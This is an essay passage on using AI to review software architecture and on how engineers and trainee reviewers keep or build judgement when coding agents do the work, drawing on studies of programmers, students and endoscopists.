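In a smaller study, *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents*, Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel (2026) had two architects and an AI system rate the documents of two projects on 25 statements, such as whether the documents justified the main design decisions. The AI's ratings differed from the architects' by an average of 27% for a well-documented project and 43% for one with little documentation. If these are percentages of the scale, two people who picked their ratings at random would differ by about 40%,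 so the AI's ratings for the second project were no better than random guesses. The researchers used Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which were already old, and have since replaced them. The ratings also covered only the quality of the documents, which can be good even when the design is bad.

The same team runs a service that assesses software for German local authorities. They first tried AI models for nearly everything, then switched to ordinary programs for most criteria because the results must be stable and the service must handle more than 100 products. They kept AI for a few questions that are hard to answer with fixed rules, such as whether people are rude to one another in a project's discussions.

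In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) found that an AI reviewer can also alter an architecture. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to one function of a web application. One version used the Spring framework, where programmers usually add each new rule to existing code. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule is a separate piece connected to the rest. Sagenschneider repeated this ten times for each framework under five conditions, such as asking for well-structured code or running an automatic quality check. In one condition, a second agent reviewed every change and the first then revised its work.

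The total complexity of the code hardly depended on the condition, but its arrangement did. In the OfficeFloor version, only the AI reviewer had much effect, gathering the code into fewer places, which written instructions and automatic checks had not done. It is unclear whether the new arrangement was better, though the measures of comprehension, cost and time were better for the more concentrated codebase. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, but this result does not favour the framework, because OfficeFloor spreads code out.

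In most comparisons, the interventions also made the system less likely to pass every test accumulated to date, although each rule worked on its own more than 99% of the time. Small risks add up over a long series of changes. If 60 rules each had an independent 99% chance of working, all 60 would work together only about 55% of the time. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer should therefore rerun all the old tests after each revision, and ask from time to time whether people want the structure the reviewer is producing.

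### A reviewer with the author's training

When one AI reviews another's design, both may have learned from the same data. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may fail to notice the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. The same could happen with architecture. A model trained on thousands of small programs that keep everything in one database may choose that design for a hospital and then approve it as normal.

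Shared blind spots could make a second review much less useful. Suppose a design contains 100 flaws and the first reviewer misses ten. A second reviewer who catches 90% of flaws, independently of the first, would leave about one. If the second reviewer shares most of the first one's blind spots and catches only two of the ten, eight remain, but the organisation would see two approvals in either case.

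Starting a new session may stop an agent from favouring its own design, but it does not change the agent's training. Assigning roles has a similar limit, because it can change what a model looks for without giving it knowledge it lacks. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* used the same model for the architect and the evaluation team in each run, with instructions for the architect to be defensive and the team to be sceptical.

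Monperrus proposes having several different models review each change and requiring them to agree. Konrad and colleagues cite research suggesting that each model has its own coding style. But models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same public code, so their agreement may be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

Human reviewers share some of this background too, since models learn from the books and discussions that engineers read. But people also know things nobody has written down. A technician, for example, may remember that the backup server has never started properly. Such a reviewer may find fewer flaws than an AI and still be the better second reviewer, if the flaws they find are ones the AI misses. An organisation could check this by giving both reviewers old designs whose failures it already knows, and counting the problems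 that neither finds.

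## If AI does the building, how do reviewers acquire judgement?

A technician who remembers that a backup server has never started properly learned this by working on the system. Engineers who can tell that a framework will be hard to upgrade have often struggled through an upgrade themselves. If coding agents take over this work, today's experienced engineers can still review designs, but it is unclear how their successors will learn to do so.

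*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, warns that organisations that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. This is exaggerated, since people with a few years' experience today will be senior by then, and many of today's seniors will still be working. But a shortage of seniors would grow every year. Hiring juniors helps only if they still learn when agents write most of the code.

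Experience can greatly affect how people read a program. LaToza's *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs* cites a 2007 study in which an experienced developer needed one minute to see that a piece of code was "just updating a cache", or refreshing a stored copy of some data. Two less experienced developers could still describe only the individual steps after 38 and 51 minutes. The example doesn't show whether the experienced developer learned to do this by writing such code or by reading other people's. If reading is enough, people could still learn it when agents write the code.

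### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning on the job. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half without one.

The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could see the developer's code and write a complete solution. Afterwards, both groups took a 27-point quiz without AI. They had to find errors, work out what code did and explain the ideas behind the library, but did not have to write code.

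| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Developers who finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors the typical developer ran into | 1 | 3 |

The quiz scores come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap in scores is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in time could easily be. A pilot study with 20 other developers also found lower quiz scores in the AI group.

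The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned by fixing the errors they ran into, some of which forced them to understand how Trio works. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors separately, and they had not planned to compare types of question. If they are right, anyone who trains reviewers should be worried, since explaining why something fails is a large part of reviewing.

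Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What the developers did | Number | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
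| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The developers chose how they worked, so the table does not show that asking questions raises scores. People who like to understand things may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. The groups are also tiny. But the two developers in the top row took only about five minutes longer than those who left everything to the AI, so it would be worth assigning people to each method to see whether the difference in scores remains.

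The quiz measured what people remembered about one library, Trio, within minutes of using it. Nobody had to decide whether Trio suited a particular system, compare it with an alternative or predict how hard it would be to replace. Someone could do badly on the quiz and still be good at those things. The experiment is better evidence about how people learn the technical knowledge reviewers use than about architectural judgement.

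### Whether faster work makes up for it

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but disputes the finding that AI saved no time. Half of the AI group had retyped some or all of the AI's code instead of pasting it. The rest were about 25% faster than the group without AI. The assistant also used an old model. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI saves no time, especially now that agents can do much longer tasks by themselves.

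Goedecke also points out that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. An engineer who learns 75% as much from each task but completes twice as many would learn one and a half times as much.

The figures in the experiment do not support this for the assistant the developers used. The AI group scored about 75% as high as the other group on average and could have done about 9% more tasks in the same time, which multiplies out to about 81% as much learning. The four developers who had the AI write everything would have needed to do about 1.7 times as many tasks to catch up, which a modern agent might well make possible. This calculation is crude because quiz scores do not add up across tasks. An engineer with a shallow grasp of ten libraries may be unable to find an error in any of them.

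For architecture, breadth may be more valuable. An engineer who directs agents to build ten payment systems sees ten designs and can find out within days which ones lose money when the network fails. Having agents build competing versions of the same system would make the comparison even clearer. But if a framework takes three years to become painful to upgrade, building the first version faster won't reveal the problem any sooner. An engineer with ten projects may also pay less attention to how each one turns out. Faster building therefore gives people more practice at judgements with quick feedback, which were already the easiest to learn.

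Goedecke also suggests that engineers may one day have to spend 20% of their time studying their programs, as doctors take courses to keep up their skills. That is a day a week, and a company under pressure to deliver could easily cancel it.

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar questions whether the lost knowledge always matters. Programmers have repeatedly stopped learning the details below the level they work at. Hardly anyone inspects the instructions a compiler produces, and anyone who tried to understand everything could not build anything large. On this view, a reviewer needs to understand only the level that matters for the decision.

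This is a good argument against requiring every reviewer to write Trio code from memory. It is weaker when an agent chooses the database and the framework, because those are the choices an architecture reviewer has to understand. Haldar also concedes that people cannot yet trust agents as they trust compilers, and cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automated factories. Bainbridge observed that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, for which they no longer get practice.

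### Later experiments and longer records

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a coding agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

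The agent users did the task faster and better but scored much lower on 12 questions testing how well they understood their own code. The students then had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot's help. The agent users did about as well as the others, apparently because starting from better code made up for understanding it less.

Students who reviewed the agent's work still scored below the chatbot group's average. The seven who approved its changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. The seven also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, so their reviewing may explain only part of their lead.

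However, the agent users did not clearly do worse on one of the four types of question, which asked what the page would do if someone changed a piece of the code. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to an architecture reviewer's job than remembering which functions a file contains, so the study is weaker evidence of harm to reviewers than its overall result suggests. The students also did not know they would be questioned, and a reviewer who expects to answer for a design might read it more carefully.

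Other experiments show that AI does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys studies in which people learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. In one, neither of two AI groups learned more than the comparison group. In another, unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, whereas Shen and Tamkin found that AI lowered scores by 0.74. One likely reason is that people with a tutor are trying to learn, while Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as they could. Most companies give their programmers instructions more like Shen and Tamkin's.

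These experiments lasted hours or weeks. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, but looked for signs of it in users' practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use gained slightly less in rating, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for contests that ban AI, the relationship was weaker and could be due to chance.

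Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and that mainly the second group gets through the qualifying rounds. That fits the data, but other explanations might too, because solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign of skill. Unlike architects, contest programmers also learn almost at once whether their answer is right.

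Yao also describes a trial with patent lawyers, whose work is closer to architecture because drafting a patent takes professional judgement. Autor and colleagues gave some lawyers AI for three months, then set a task to be done without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. If architects are similar, AI could improve the judgement of experienced architects while some junior ones fall behind.

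Engineers do seem to be getting less practice at writing code. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. They found that 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and that their work had shifted towards checking. The survey also asked about skills, but the paper does not report those answers, so it cannot show whether the engineers became better or worse at checking.

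### Endoscopists after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

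If AI caused the whole decline, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. But this was not a randomised comparison. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients before and after differed in several ways, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

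A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

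| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI for other patients and may have got used to waiting for its marks. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study that others need to test.

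The inexperienced Norwegian doctors are the most relevant to training reviewers. These doctors had not clearly improved in the about 17 months between their first and last phases, after the researchers allowed for differences between patients. AI might have slowed their learning, or they might have stopped improving even without it. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no inexperienced doctors who worked without AI throughout.

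Even if endoscopists were proven to lose skill, we could infer little about people who have never built a system, because their risk is never acquiring the skill in the first place. But the hospitals did record what doctors found without AI, so researchers could look for a decline. Software organisations could do the same by giving reviewers an old design with known flaws every six months and counting how many flaws they find without help. This would also show who is ready to review. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who knew little about web programming produced work as good as the others' when they had an agent, so a manager could not have identified the more knowledgeable students from their work.

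### Ways of training reviewers

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) calls for research on teaching people to divide up work, review it and judge when not to delegate it. Until more of this research is done, organisations have to choose between methods that have only indirect evidence or none.

The most obvious method is to have future reviewers build a small version of a system by hand. A trainee at a bank could write a payment service that runs on two computers, disconnect them halfway through a payment and try to work out where the money went. Shen and Tamkin's results partly support this, because the group without AI learned more. But the seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored almost as well, at 65%. Fixing errors may matter more than typing the code. If so, an agent could write the routine parts and the trainee could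 write the connections between services, where designs often go wrong. Building a small version in two weeks would still teach the trainee nothing about how a system changes over ten years. No experiment has shown that the exercise improves architecture reviews.

Another method is for reviewers to make their own predictions before looking at the agent's design. For a hospital's record system, a reviewer would write down which database they would choose, how many servers the system needs and what is most likely to fail. Sánchez suggests that doctors similarly form their own hypothesis before consulting AI, but presents this as a proposal, not a finding. Yao cites a study in which doctors thought more critically when a system disagreed with their own assessment, and less when it agreed. Reviewers need an opinion of their own to notice such a disagreement. The study also suggests that a reviewer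 who happens to make the same mistake as the agent may stop looking. The method takes only a few minutes, so it seems worth trying even though nobody appears to have tested it on architecture reviewers.

Reviewers could also be on call for failures in the systems they approve. They would learn within weeks about some mistakes they would otherwise never discover. This should work best if reviewers try to find the cause of a failure before asking an agent, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who kept asking AI to fix or check their code had the lowest scores. On-call duty teaches people about failures, but not about structures that slow down every change. It is also untested as a way of training reviewers, and people who are tired or hurrying to restore a service may learn very little.

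Organisations could use old decisions to teach trainees about consequences that take years to appear. A trainee would read what a team knew when it chose a framework five years ago, predict how much work the upgrades would take, and only then see the actual figure. The order matters because almost any failure looks predictable afterwards. Someone could go through 30 such decisions in a month, whereas making them and waiting for the results would take most of a career. The cases also have to include decisions that went well, or trainees will learn to object to everything. A strong argument for this method is that it gives people the clear feedback architects usually lack, but its effect on later reviews is unknown too. It also needs records that many companies do not keep.

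AI itself might help reviewers acquire judgement. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should help developers learn while they work. The best evidence that this could work comes from school mathematics. In a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao summarises, ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. Similarly, before showing its own answer, an agent could ask a trainee what happens when the other bank's confirmation fails to arrive. Students in a course have a reason to put up with such questions, but programmers with a deadline may switch them off.

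### Who answers for an AI-written change

Some remedies rely on responsibility instead of training. One rule holds whoever submits an AI-written change responsible for it as if they had written it. Another requires a senior engineer to approve the change. Both give someone a reason to understand the change, but there is little evidence that either improves judgement.

People who have to approve something do not always examine it, as the firm that certified the Florida bridge and many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey showed. A person can accept responsibility for a design and still lack the time or knowledge to judge it.

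Contributors would learn more from a rule making them responsible for their changes if they also had to explain those changes. Before a bank accepts a new refund service, a colleague could spend ten minutes asking the contributor to explain, without the agent's help, why the service needs its own database and how they would add payment in instalments. Naur thought that being able to justify a program's design and say how to change it showed that a programmer had the theory of the program. A contributor who cannot answer at least finds out what they have not understood. The colleague should vary the questions, because people might learn to prepare good answers to the usual ones.

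Requiring senior engineers to approve changes uses judgement they already have, and may protect a system while juniors are learning. But it could become unworkable. If eight juniors each submit five AI-written changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, one senior engineer would need more than 13 hours a day to review them all. Limiting the rule to architectural changes would make it manageable, provided someone recognises which changes are architectural.

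The rule may also prevent juniors from learning if they get used to leaving the decision to someone else. They could instead write their own verdict first, and the senior engineer could explain any disagreement. Each review would take longer, but juniors would have few other chances to hear why an experienced engineer distrusts a design that passes all its tests.
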